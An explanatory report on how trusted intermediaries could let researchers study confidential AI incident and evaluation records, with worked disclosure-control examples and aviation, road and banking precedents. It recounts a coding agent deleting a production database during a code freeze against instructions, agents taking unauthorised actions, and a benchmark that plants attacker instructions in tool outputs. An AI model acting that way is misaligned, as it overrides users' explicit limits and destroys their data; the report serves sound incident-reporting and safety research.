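# Researcher access to confidential AI incident and evaluation records through trusted intermediaries

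## What AI incident and evaluation records are, and why outsiders rarely see them

Companies that build or run AI systems keep records of what goes wrong with those systems and of the tests they run on them. Regulators hold some of these records too. Researchers outside these organisations (the record holders) rarely see them, although many questions about AI safety depend on what the records contain. One proposed remedy is a trusted intermediary, a third party that sees or holds the confidential records and controls what researchers and the public learn from them. The intermediary might be a professional body (a membership organisation of practitioners, such as a medical college), a research organisation or an independent evaluator. Under aggregation-only terms, it may release pooled figures or findings but may not identify any single record or company.

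An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. An organisation about to connect one to its databases would want to know how many runs per thousand include an action that nobody authorised. No public source gives that rate for agents in ordinary use. Press reports and security advisories describe single cases, usually bad ones, while the count of uneventful runs stays in the companies' logs.

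The missing quantity is an exposure denominator, the amount of use (in runs, hours or miles) needed to turn a count of incidents into a rate. Twenty unauthorised actions are two per thousand runs if there were 10,000 runs and 0.002 per thousand if there were ten million, but a newspaper reader would see the same twenty stories either way. Aviation has long had such a denominator, which is why the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* can state that air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970.

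### What the files contain

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define an incident as an event that caused real-world harm or could have but did not (a near miss). They offer this as a working definition and note that there was no consensus on the term as of July 2025.

Because of this disagreement, two companies with identical agents could report quite different totals, depending on which definition they use. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, accept a near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the injury or loss. A robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because the safeguard was built in. If an agent tries to delete a customer's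 files and a permission check in the same product blocks it, the event looks like a near miss on Wei and Heim's wording but probably doesn't qualify under the database's rule.

An incident record is the file on one such event. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe a July 2025 case in which a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. They established from public sources that the agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, within a task the user had delegated to it. A full record of such an event would also include the model version, the user's messages, every command with its time, the agent's credentials and permissions, any warning or confirmation step, the extent of the loss and recovery, the company's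 own analysis of the cause, and whether other customers had experienced the same failure. Much of this raw material is generated routinely. *Grounding AI Policy*, a report by Nicholas (2024) for the Center for Democracy & Technology, lists timestamps, session identifiers, system versions, error logs, refusals and usage policy violations among the data that can accompany a chatbot conversation.

An evaluation record is the material behind a reported test result. For example, a developer might report that its agent resisted 95% of attacks. The full record would contain the tasks, the model's settings, the tools and time it had, the transcript of each attempt, the scoring rules, the scores, the runs that crashed or that staff threw out, and any staff notes on why the agent failed.

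Access to a test's tasks alone can change how one interprets its scores. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a public test of AI agents whose 1,054 basic cases pair each of 17 user tools with each of 62 attacks. Every case hides an attacker's instruction in a tool's output, so the test doesn't measure how agents fail when nobody is attacking them. Yet their registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which did actual harm. Kumar and colleagues could find this gap because InjecAgent's cases are public. An outsider who has only the percentage score from a developer's private test cannot make the same check.

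### Four levels of release

"Access" to such files can mean very different things across proposals. The table separates four levels of access by what the researcher receives. The examples are invented.

| Level of release | What the researcher receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | The whole file, with names and logs | Commands, permissions and internal analysis for one deletion at one named company |
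| De-identified record | A single file without names and identifying details | "A coding agent with write access deleted a customer's database; the product had no confirmation step" |
| Aggregate | Figures pooled over many files | 40 unauthorised deletions in 2 million runs at five companies |
| Finding without figures | A conclusion in words | "Confirmation steps prevented most unauthorised deletions" |

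De-identified records and aggregates both omit names, so people easily confuse them. A de-identified record keeps the order of events, which lets a researcher study how the failure came about but may also reveal which company was involved. Anyone who followed the Replit story, for example, would recognise it without the names. An aggregate is much less likely to reveal the company, and it shows how often something happens and under what broad conditions.

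Readers have to take a finding most on trust when it comes without figures. Outsiders cannot tell whether "most" means 55% or 95%, or whether the analyst chose sensible categories. Nicholas raises a similar worry about transparency reports, in which companies summarise their own data. These reports carry little risk to privacy, Nicholas says, but their methods can be opaque and they can end up serving the company's interests.

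These levels describe what outsiders can see, which may differ from what the intermediary sees. For example, an intermediary may read every record in full but publish only one sentence.

### Why record holders refuse, and where pooling helps

Pooling answers the objection about customer privacy better than it answers any other. Nicholas points out that people turn to chatbots for medical advice and therapy, and that employees paste in source code and confidential business data. If an agent misused someone's mailbox, the incident file may well include much of that person's email. A count of such incidents does not expose this information, provided the count is large enough that nobody can trace it to one person.

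Pooling has more mixed results for trade secrets. Full transcripts are valuable to competitors. In an example Nicholas cites from 2023, researchers at UC Berkeley trained a model on 70,000 conversations that users of a commercial chatbot had shared. The model came close to the leading commercial systems of the time and cost about $300 to train. Pooling removes that danger, since a table of rates is useless as training data. But the denominators of those rates are also commercial information, because a company may not want its rivals to know how many agent runs it serves or in which industries. Adding several companies' figures together conceals each one's share, but if only two contribute, either can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's.

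The risk of lawsuits and regulatory penalties gives a company reason to withhold its analysis of an incident's causes from anyone who might pass it on. Wei and Heim observe that one reporting system can seldom serve both learning and accountability, because the prospect of a fine deters the voluntary reports that learning depends on. Pooling records from several companies stops claimants from identifying their own cases in a published figure. But the intermediary then holds a second copy of the underlying files, and a court might order it to produce them unless the law protects them. The pooled figure can also be used against the companies. If it shows that they knew of forty near misses of one kind, someone injured by a later event of that kind can argue that the danger was foreseeable.

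Attackers can use a detailed account of how an agent got round a permission check to do the same, at least until the company closes the gap. Releasing only aggregates keeps that detail from attackers, but also from defenders, who need to know which check failed and how. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked information and incident sharing second among all priorities for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. It proposes trusted channels for sharing incident reports and threat intelligence among AI companies, wider industry and government, but its summary does not list academic researchers among the recipients. Some of the authors work for firms that sell security services to AI companies, as they disclose, and stand to gain if others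 adopt their recommendations.

The remaining reason outsiders rarely see these records is reputation. Nicholas notes that researchers might find that people use a product in harmful ways or that it works less well than its maker promised. Pooling figures across many companies protects each company's reputation, but an aggregate of a single company's records does not, because everyone knows whose rate it is. Pooling also removes the comparison between companies that a buyer choosing between two agents wants.

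### What public collections offer

Researchers without access to confidential records work from public sources. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone, and its editors sort them into numbered incidents with the supporting news articles, court filings or other documents attached. An entry names the alleged developer, the organisation that used the system, the people harmed and the system itself, and describes the event in about 500 characters. Atherton and McGregor state that the database records publicly documented allegations and does not independently adjudicate every factual claim.

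Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database from May through July 2026, bringing the highest incident number to 1618. The database's *Large language model developers* page appears to list an incident numbered 1783, so the database has probably grown a good deal since. It may hold fewer live entries than its highest number, because editors retire identifiers when they merge duplicates.

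The database's contents depend on what journalists covered and where the editors looked. At least fifteen of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, compared with eleven in the whole category of agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Atherton explains that reports of manipulated media around an election there led him to search older local coverage, and he warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Searches of Balkan news sources for cases that the database had missed also contributed heavily to the preceding *AI Incident Roundup* by Atherton (2026), which has 109 entries for February through April.

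This makes trends hard to interpret. Booth (2026) wrote in *TIME*, citing the database, that reported incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The rise might reflect more dangerous systems, wider use of the same systems, or greater eagerness to report incidents, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

The database also contains little technical detail. Its editors began tagging companies' official responses to incidents, hoping to fill gaps in press coverage, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found very few on record. Even the severity of harm can be hard to judge from these records. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents from the database on ten kinds of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The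 sample is tiny, and differences in experience and judgement contributed to the low score, but the report also names incomplete incident reports as a likely cause.

The largest collection is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which lists about 19,565 incidents and hazards taken from news articles. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines hazards as events or circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident. The monitor is more than ten times the size of the AI Incident Database mainly because the OECD uses broader inclusion criteria and a different unit of counting.

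The Agent Incident Registry comes closest to answering the question about agents and their authority. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records when they froze the catalogue on 5 September 2026. Each record has a source and a verbatim quotation. They disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for AI agents, and they are unusually frank about what the catalogue cannot show.

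Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. This share is not a probability of harm, because it depends on how many vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations the catalogue includes, and these almost never involve a victim. One independent research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and without the ten most prolific sources the share rises to 40%. The same problem affects the registry's apparently most alarming pattern, a rise in the share with actual harm from 8% for simple assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole catalogue so that each group had the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares were 42% and 45% respectively, although some of the subgroups used in the adjustment contain only one or two records.

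The sources do not establish tool access for any of the 487 records. For 390 of them, the sources contain no information on whether a safeguard held or failed. Too few sources describe the agent's authority for Kumar and colleagues to analyse it. So besides lacking a denominator, researchers often cannot tell what an agent had permission to do, and therefore whether it exceeded that permission, even in failures that became public.

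Wei and Heim attribute much of the weakness of public AI databases to a lack of participation by companies and governments; most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. Older industries have better reporting. One study they cite estimated that the US aviation regulator's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, and an American database of dam incidents draws on federal programmes, dam engineers and professional organisations. Eight of the nine safety-critical industries they reviewed have reporting systems that go beyond independent databases.

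## What aggregation-only terms permit

Before publishing a total, an intermediary working under aggregation-only terms has to decide whether someone could work out a single company's figure from it. National statistical offices face the same problem when they publish the turnover of an industry with few firms. They handle it through disclosure control, the rules and checks that stop a published statistic from revealing a person, company or event. The standard rules for business data are in the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a manual for European statistical institutes, and in the UK Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026).

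Suppose five AI developers tell an intermediary how many unauthorised actions their agents took in one quarter. Developer A reports 40 incidents, B reports 12, C reports 5, D reports 2 and E reports 1. The intermediary wants to publish only the total, 60. But each developer knows its own figure. People in the industry also know who the five developers are, and can guess that A, which has the most customers, had the most incidents.

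### Minimum counts

The simplest rule sets a minimum number of contributors for any published figure, which statisticians call a cell. A total from one company is that company's own figure, and a total from two lets each company subtract its own figure to find the other's, so Hundepool and colleagues give three as the usual minimum. In the UK, the Statistics of Trade Act 1947 also bars statisticians from revealing how many businesses contributed to a figure when there were fewer than five. The total of 60 has five contributors, so it meets a minimum of three or of five.

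The minimum applies to the number of companies, not the number of incidents, so a category with 40 incidents is unsafe if all 40 came from A. The Government Analysis Function treats companies under common ownership as one contributor, so a developer that files separate reports for its chatbot and its coding agent still counts once.

Raising the minimum above three adds limited protection, because it does not help a contributor when all the others publish their figures. Hundepool and colleagues imagine a cell with 100 firms, 99 of which have to publish their own figures because they are listed on the stock market. Anyone can subtract those 99 figures from the cell's total to find the last firm's figure, and a minimum of 50 would not prevent this. The same would happen to E if the other four developers published their incident counts in their transparency reports.

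Offices also vary in how strictly they apply the minimum. Ritchie (2021), in *10 is the safest number that there’s ever been*, distinguishes rules-based offices, where the minimum is a hard limit on publication, from principles-based ones, where it matters less but still affects how well checking runs.

### Dominance and the p% rule

B can subtract its own 12 from 60 and learn that A had at most 48 incidents, which is within 20% of the true figure. Someone outside the five can learn only that A had at most 60, which is 50% too high. Hundepool and colleagues show that, unless contributors share their figures, no one can use this kind of subtraction to estimate the largest contributor's figure more closely than the second-largest contributor can.

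Two rules test for this danger. Under the dominance rule, a total is unsafe if the largest *n* contributors account for more than *k*% of it. Under the p% rule, it is unsafe if the amount left after removing the two largest contributions is less than *p*% of the largest. With X as the total and x₁ and x₂ as the two largest contributions, the total is unsafe when

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The left-hand side is the number of incidents at C, D and E. B cannot separate these from A's, so this number is the error in B's estimate. Here it is 60 − 40 − 12 = 8. The total passes at p = 15, because 8 is more than 15% of 40, which is 6. It fails at p = 25, because 8 is less than 25% of 40, which is 10.

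| Rule | Calculation for the total of 60 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 contributors | 5 | Pass |
| Largest contributor at most 60% | 40 of 60 = 67% | Fail |
| Largest contributor at most 75% | 40 of 60 = 67% | Pass |
| Two largest at most 90% | 52 of 60 = 87% | Pass |
| p% rule, p = 10 | 8 against 4 | Pass |
| p% rule, p = 15 | 8 against 6 | Pass |
| p% rule, p = 25 | 8 against 10 | Fail |

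These settings are all ordinary. The Government Analysis Function lists the three dominance settings as examples and says that *p* typically lies between 5 and 25. Under the manual, whoever is responsible for the data chooses the settings according to how much risk they will accept, so the same total may or may not be publishable depending on their choice. Developers who contribute voluntarily could make a high *p* a condition of taking part.

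Hundepool and colleagues prefer the p% rule because a dominance rule that looks only at the largest firm ignores what the second-largest knows. In their example, the two largest firms contribute 50,000 and 49,000 to a total of 100,000. The total passes a 90% dominance test because no firm contributes close to 90% of it. But the second firm can subtract its own 49,000 and work out that its rival contributed at most 51,000, an estimate only 2% too high. The Government Analysis Function describes the dominance rule as protecting against outsiders and the p% rule as protecting against other contributors. The p% rule therefore suits incident totals better, since rival developers are the best-informed readers of those totals and have the most to gain from working out each other's figures.

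Both manuals tell offices to keep the value of *p* secret. In the example, if B knew that the intermediary used p = 15, it could infer from the fact that the total was published that the remainder was at least 15% of A's count. B would then know that A had at most 41 incidents (48/1.15 = 41.7). The secrecy also prevents researchers from checking whether the intermediary withheld a figure for a good reason.

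The p% rule in its basic form also assumes that contributors act alone and know little about the smaller companies. If B and C share their counts, they can subtract their combined 17 from the total and learn that A's count is at most 43. An outside evaluator who had worked for both could do the same subtraction without any collusion. Alternatively, B might already be able to estimate the combined count of C, D and E to within 50%, or between 4 and 12. B could then place A's count between 36 and 44, within 10% of the true figure. Hundepool and colleagues describe an extended rule that accounts for such prior knowledge, and the total fails that rule even at p = 15.

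### Subtracting one figure from another

A researcher will usually want more than one number. Suppose the intermediary sorts the 60 incidents by what the agent did. It sees the whole table below but would publish only the right-hand column.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted files | 15 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 26 |
| Disclosed data | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| Made payments | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
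| All incidents | 40 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 60 |

Only A and B had payment incidents, so publishing the total of 11 would let each work out the other's count. The intermediary therefore withholds that figure, which statisticians call primary suppression. But any reader can recover it by calculating 60 − 26 − 23. To prevent this, the intermediary also has to withhold the figure for a second category (secondary suppression), even though that figure would have been safe to publish by itself.

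The choice of which category to withhold alongside payments matters. If the intermediary withholds the 23 disclosures, readers can still work out that disclosures and payments total 34. A contributed 25 of those and B contributed 6, leaving 3 from the others. That is less than 15% of A's 25, so the combined total fails the p% rule at p = 15. If the intermediary withholds the 26 deletions instead, readers can work out that deletions and payments total 37, of which A contributed 24, B 8 and the others 5. This total passes, because 15% of 24 is 3.6, which is less than 5. The intermediary therefore publishes a count for only one of the three categories, disclosures, and 37 of the 60 incidents have no published type.

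Losses on this scale are normal in small tables. The Government Analysis Function warns that one unsafe cell can require up to three secondary suppressions. For household surveys, it advises producers to consider withholding a table once they have suppressed more than 60% of it. An office can avoid secondary suppression by omitting the overall total, as Hundepool and colleagues point out, but the total is the figure most readers want.

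Publishing rates instead of counts doesn't avoid these rules. If the intermediary divides the 11 payment incidents by the number of agent runs, anyone who can estimate the runs can multiply the rate by that estimate and get about 11. Hundepool and colleagues say that ratios usually need no protection of this kind, but they make an exception where outsiders can estimate the denominator closely. That exception could easily apply in an industry of five companies, where the largest may publicise its usage figures.

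Subtraction also works between publications, which statisticians call differencing. Suppose E leaves the scheme and asks for its data to be removed, and the intermediary republishes the same quarter's total as 59. The new total passes the p% rule at p = 15 on its own, with a remainder of 7 against a threshold of 6. But anyone who kept the old total can subtract the new one and see that E had 1 incident. The Government Analysis Function describes a similar accidental disclosure, in which an office publishes an industry's turnover and then answers a freedom of information request for the same industry minus one business.

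Cell suppression generally gives no protection against differencing. The Government Analysis Function recommends keeping to fixed categories and checking each special request against the standard tables. It also recommends checking for consistency with earlier special requests, unless that would take an unreasonable amount of work. This check would get harder each time an intermediary answered a researcher's custom question, because each new figure could be combined with any earlier one.

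The Government Analysis Function prefers rounding for tables of counts, often to multiples of five. This would help E, since the intermediary would normally publish 59 as either 55 or 60, and a reader could not conclude from either figure that E had exactly one incident. It would do little for A, because the total would fall from 60 to 20 if A left, and rounding to multiples of five cannot hide a drop of 40.

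### Adding noise

The rules so far test a figure against particular attacks. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) developed differential privacy, which instead limits how much any published answer can depend on one record. A trusted server computes the true answer and adds random noise before releasing it.

The formal definition compares two databases, X and X′, that differ by one record. *Formally Private Definitions, Fundamental Mechanisms, and Algorithms* gives it as follows. A procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

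Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) ∈ S]

The publisher chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value means stronger protection. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so including a record can make any result at most about 1.65 times as likely as it would be without that record. A reader can therefore learn little from the result about whether the record was included, whatever else they know.

A common method draws the noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its spread depends on a scale, b, which the publisher sets at

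b = sensitivity / ε

Sensitivity is the most that one record could change the answer. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 times b.

The outcome depends heavily on what the publisher counts as one record. OpenDP's *The Local Model* calls this the unit of privacy and distinguishes protection for single events from protection for whole users. O'Reilly's *Eyes on the Privacy Unit* rates the choice as at least as important as the choice of ε, and the case of the five developers supports this. If the intermediary wants to hide any single incident, the sensitivity is 1. At ε = 0.5, the noise then has a scale of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.8. The published total would fall within 6 of the true total of 60 about 95% of the time, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

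If the intermediary wants to hide a whole company that may contribute up to 40 incidents, the sensitivity is 40. The noise then has a scale of 80 and a standard deviation of about 113, nearly twice the total. The published number of incidents would be negative almost a quarter of the time.

Hiding single incidents still protects a customer who appears in one incident, and E, whose whole record is one incident. It also guards against differencing, because the gap between two noisy totals no longer reveals that E had one incident. But it gives A almost no protection. The guarantee weakens with the number of incidents it covers, and for A's 40 incidents the effective ε is 40 × 0.5 = 20, which allows a result to be hundreds of millions of times as likely with those incidents as without them.

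The intermediary could reduce the noise by capping what each company contributes. A tight cap keeps noise low but biases the result by cutting off the extreme values, which may be the most interesting ones (*Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy*, 2024). With a cap of 10, the five developers' counts become 10, 10, 5, 2 and 1. They add up to 28, less than half the true total. The noise has a standard deviation of about 28, so the published figure would also be very uncertain.

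It could also choose a larger ε, as some technology companies do. Apple's systems for collecting usage data have values from 2 to 16 for each user's data on each day, according to the blog *Ted is writing things*. At ε = 8, the noise needed to hide a company with up to 40 incidents has a standard deviation of only 7. But the guarantee then allows some results to be almost 3,000 times as likely with the company's data as without it, which is unlikely to reassure most lawyers. Repeated releases also weaken the guarantee. A developer that appears in four quarterly totals, each at ε = 0.5, has a combined guarantee of ε = 2.

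The same difficulty arises in business statistics. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (2023) gives the example of rural areas where one hospital or large retailer provides most of the jobs. It criticises the p% rule for offering no formal guarantee, and ordinary differential privacy for forcing a choice between unreasonable noise and unreasonable bias. It proposes varying the strength of protection by record, so that large contributors get less protection. *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2024) reduces how quickly protection weakens as a record's influence grows. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) measures differences between firms on a square-root scale, so that a larger firm gets more uncertainty in absolute terms but less in proportion to its size.

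These methods would make A's figure easier to estimate than E's. *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* defends this by arguing that large firms often have to make public statements about such values anyway. That argument is reasonable for employment or turnover but weaker for AI incidents, since a developer that already published its incident counts would have little need for an intermediary.

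### Five developers and 300 hospitals

The same rules cause little difficulty in an industry of many similar organisations. Suppose that 300 hospitals report a total of 3,600 incidents and none reports more than 40. Without the two largest contributions, at least 3,520 incidents remain. That is at least 88 times the most that any hospital reported, so the total passes the p% rule at any setting an office would use. Noise with a standard deviation of 113, enough to hide any hospital's entire contribution at ε = 0.5, is about 3% of the total. The same noise is 188% of the five developers' total.

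Pooling therefore protects confidentiality well among hundreds of hospitals but poorly among five AI developers, and better technology for handling the records doesn't change this. Secure computation lets several parties calculate a joint total without showing one another their inputs, but B can still subtract 12 from the result. An intermediary for AI incidents has to give up some detail, some speed or some confidentiality.

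The usual first step is to use coarser categories, and the Government Analysis Function recommends redesigning a table before suppressing anything in it. The intermediary could merge deletions and payments into "changes made without permission", with 37 incidents from all five developers. The merged figure is safe at p = 15, but a bank interested in payments could not tell how many of the 37 incidents involved them. Even the total of 60, the broadest category, fails at p = 25, and merging categories cannot increase the number of developers beyond five.

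If every quarter looks the same, a longer period doesn't change whether the total passes. The annual figures would be 160, 48, 20, 8 and 4. The remainder after the two largest is 32, which is 20% of 160, the same proportion as in the quarterly figures, so the annual total passes and fails at the same settings. A longer period does help with rare events, since C, D and E might each have a payment incident during the year and so add to a category that had only two contributors. It also reduces the effect of the noise that hides single incidents, which is about 1% of the annual total of 240, compared with 5% of the quarterly total.

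Delaying publication does not change what can be calculated from the figures, but it makes the result less useful to a rival. The Government Analysis Function notes that recent business data may have high value to competitors. Old figures are also less useful to safety researchers, particularly if developers have replaced the agents that the figures describe.

Consent from the company that is hardest to protect can make a large difference. Hundepool and colleagues adapt the p% rule for cases where a firm has agreed to publication despite the risk. If A agrees, B becomes the largest developer that still needs protection, and A becomes the rival best placed to estimate B's count. The remainder is still 8, but the intermediary now compares it with 25% of B's count of 12, which is 3, so the total passes at p = 25.

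One developer's consent to be named can expose the others. If the intermediary publishes A's 40 alongside the total, everyone can see that the other four had 20 between them. C can subtract its own 5 and learn that B had at most 15. The remainder falls to 3, which is exactly the minimum at p = 25. B then has no safety margin, even though it agreed to nothing, so an intermediary would need to recheck its tables whenever a company agreed to be named.

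For European foreign trade statistics, offices reverse the default and protect a firm only if it asks and is the largest contributor to a total, accounting for more than a set share of it. Hundepool and colleagues explain that the standard rules would have suppressed a very large proportion of these detailed tables, and that for a long time the special rule drew no serious complaints. But trade statistics have a legal basis in a European regulation. If a voluntary AI scheme protected only the developers that asked, all five would probably ask.

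The intermediary could also publish ranges. Hundepool and colleagues discuss a method that replaces suppressed figures with intervals wide enough to be safe. They report that it has not been used, partly because statisticians believe most users prefer actual figures. Researchers who would otherwise get nothing might well accept "between 50 and 80 incidents". From that range, B could conclude only that A had at most 68.

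Findings stated in words, such as "most unauthorised payments followed a change to the agent's permissions", give readers no figures to subtract, but they can still disclose confidential information. "Every developer had at least one incident" contains no count of incidents, yet it reveals that E had one, and E may have joined the scheme on the condition that this stayed private. An intermediary therefore has to check its sentences as well as its tables, and it can't use the p% rule to check sentences.

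## What a trusted intermediary does

An intermediary's last task is to check tables and sentences before release. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether agents accidentally delete fewer files when they have to ask the user before acting. Five developers hold the relevant records. The intermediary first has to obtain those records, or permission to read them, and then decide what counts as an accidental deletion.

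Standardising, the second job, can take most of the effort because developers may define incidents and near misses differently. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes this problem among existing channels for reporting AI flaws, where organisations collect different information, sort harms into incompatible categories and have different rules about what they may share. An intermediary has to put everyone's records into one form. It also has to notice when a developer and its customer have both reported the same deletion, and follow up when a file omits the agent's permissions.

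The intermediary then approves the researcher and the project, runs the analysis or lets the researcher run it, and checks the results. It also handles disputes. For example, a developer may argue that a user requested a deletion the intermediary had labeled accidental, or a researcher may argue that the intermediary withheld a harmless figure.

In the early 2000s, the UK's Office for National Statistics developed the Five Safes, a framework that divides the question of whether to allow access into five parts. Many statistical offices and data archives now use it.

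| Part | What the intermediary decides | A possible answer for the deletion study |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Whether the purpose is lawful and worthwhile | Compare products with and without a confirmation step, but do not rank developers |
| Safe people | Whether the researchers are competent and will keep the rules | Exclude anyone who works for or advises a rival developer |
| Safe settings | Where the work happens and what can leave | A remote desktop that blocks downloads |
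| Safe data | How much detail stays in the records | Remove names and the contents of emails and files, but keep commands and permissions |
| Safe outputs | What the researchers may publish | Only figures that pass the p% rule |

An intermediary can be lenient on one part if it is strict on another. For example, the records can keep a good deal of detail if researchers work in a locked room under supervision. When records go on a public website, the intermediary can't control who uses them or where, so nearly all the protection has to come from removing detail.

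The framework is less helpful for obtaining the records and settling disputes with the companies that supplied them. Statistical offices can often compel firms to answer a survey, so they have the data before any researcher applies. An intermediary for AI incidents would probably depend on developers providing records voluntarily, so it would have to give them a reason to take part.

Existing intermediaries have worked in four ways, which differ in who handles the records. Some collect reports that people write for them. Others hold a pooled database of companies' records and run analyses on it. Some send their own staff to read files at the record holder's premises, and others admit approved researchers to a secure setting.

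### Reports written for the intermediary

The best-known collector of reports is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the US space agency NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send it accounts of mistakes and near misses. *Safe for Whom?*, published by CircleID, describes a report filed by its author, the pilot Gabriel Accascina. He had briefly entered restricted airspace in California because another radio call covered part of a controller's message. The controller had told him to remain clear, but he thought he was cleared to enter. Radar could show where the aircraft went, but explaining why it went there required knowing what he thought he had heard.

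Accascina says he reported it because NASA has no power to punish pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has that power, and it gives pilots a reason to file by waiving penalties in some cases. According to a comparison on the website TinyFish (2026), the waiver covers inadvertent violations reported within ten days, but not accidents, criminal offences or repeat offenders.

NASA also protects reporters by not keeping their names. The name is on a strip of the form, which NASA returns to the reporter as proof of filing. Analysts can telephone the reporter with questions before they return the strip. Afterwards they cannot follow up, but NASA has no name to hand over if somebody demands one.

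Anyone can search NASA's database of de-identified reports, and NASA publishes lessons from them in a bulletin called *CALLBACK*. Outside researchers can therefore read individual accounts, which aggregation-only terms would not allow. NASA can release this much because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, and a story about a misheard clearance could have come from many of them. With five AI developers, a reader could often guess the company from the product's behaviour.

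ASRS reports cannot show how often something happens, because nobody knows what share of events pilots report. For the deletion study, a system like ASRS could reveal that users approve confirmation requests without reading them, but not whether products with a confirmation step have fewer deletions per thousand runs.

### Pooled company records

American aviation has a second system, which can be used to calculate how often safety problems occur. Airlines and the FAA set up Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) in 2007, and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, holds the data. Airlines contribute data from their aircraft's flight recorders and safety reports from their employees. The recorders also capture uneventful flights, which are needed to calculate these rates.

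MITRE's agreements with the airlines keep the FAA from searching an airline's data for violations to punish. A board with members from government and industry decides which studies to run. An airline can compare its rate of unstable approaches (those that are too fast, too high or badly aligned), for example, with the pooled rate, but cannot look up a competitor's rate. Analysts can also spot an airport where crews from several airlines receive warnings about nearby terrain, a pattern that might look like chance in any one airline's data.

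MITRE does the same job for road safety in the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) launched in 2018. Carmakers supply lists of vehicles and the safety features fitted to each. MITRE matches these to police crash reports using vehicle identification numbers. Both sources are needed because police reports rarely show whether a car had automatic emergency braking, and carmakers don't hear about most crashes.

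A PARTS study released in January 2025 covered about 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. Automatic emergency braking reduced rear-end crashes by 46% in 2015 to 2017 models and by 52% in 2021 to 2023 models. The version that detects pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 9%. An earlier PARTS study of about 47 million vehicles found no statistically significant effect for that feature, so the larger pool may have made a small benefit detectable. PARTS publishes results for the partnership as a whole and does not rank manufacturers.

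The deletion study is much like the braking study in that both ask whether a safety feature reduces one kind of failure. But PARTS gets its crash records from the police, who have no stake in whether the brakes worked. With AI agents, the developer would often supply both the list of products that have a confirmation step and the list of deletions. A developer with poor logging would then appear to have a safe product. To check for this, an intermediary would need an outside record of failures, such as customers' reports or backup logs.

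Banks pool their records without a government partner. A group of them founded ORX in 2002 to share data on operational losses, which are losses from causes such as fraud, system failures and botched transactions. Members report each loss above €20,000 in a common format. ORX removes the bank's identity and shares the pooled data with all members. It also collects members' gross income by line of business as a rough measure of exposure.

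The banks take part because they need one another's data. A bank may go for years without a very large loss, so its own history is a poor guide to how much capital it should set aside for one. AI developers have a comparable reason to pool records of rare but severe failures. However, a threshold like ORX's would exclude most near misses, which cost little or nothing. Removing the threshold could overwhelm the intermediary with trivial reports.

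ORX gives outsiders much less than it gives members. It publishes summary figures, and researchers have occasionally worked with the underlying data. In 2008, for example, Eric Cope and Gianluca Antonini of IBM's Zurich laboratory published a study of whether different kinds of loss in the ORX database tend to occur together. Such projects need the consortium's agreement, whereas anyone can search the ASRS database online.

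### Analysts who go to the records

Pooling requires companies to send out copies of their files. A company that refuses might still let the intermediary's staff read the files on its premises. The American Society of Anesthesiologists has worked this way with insurers, and its reviewers summarise the insurers' malpractice claim files on a standard form. In the deletion study, a coder could read each transcript at the developer's office, and the customer's emails would stay there. The coder would record only the agent's permissions, whether there was a confirmation step, whether the user approved the action, and how much the user lost.

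This takes a lot of skilled labour. It also fixes the questions in advance, since a coder who did not record the model version must go back to the files to find it. The coder sees only the files the developer brings out. If staff filed some deletions under "customer error", the coder may never learn of them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, similarly depends on what AI companies show its staff when they work inside those companies.

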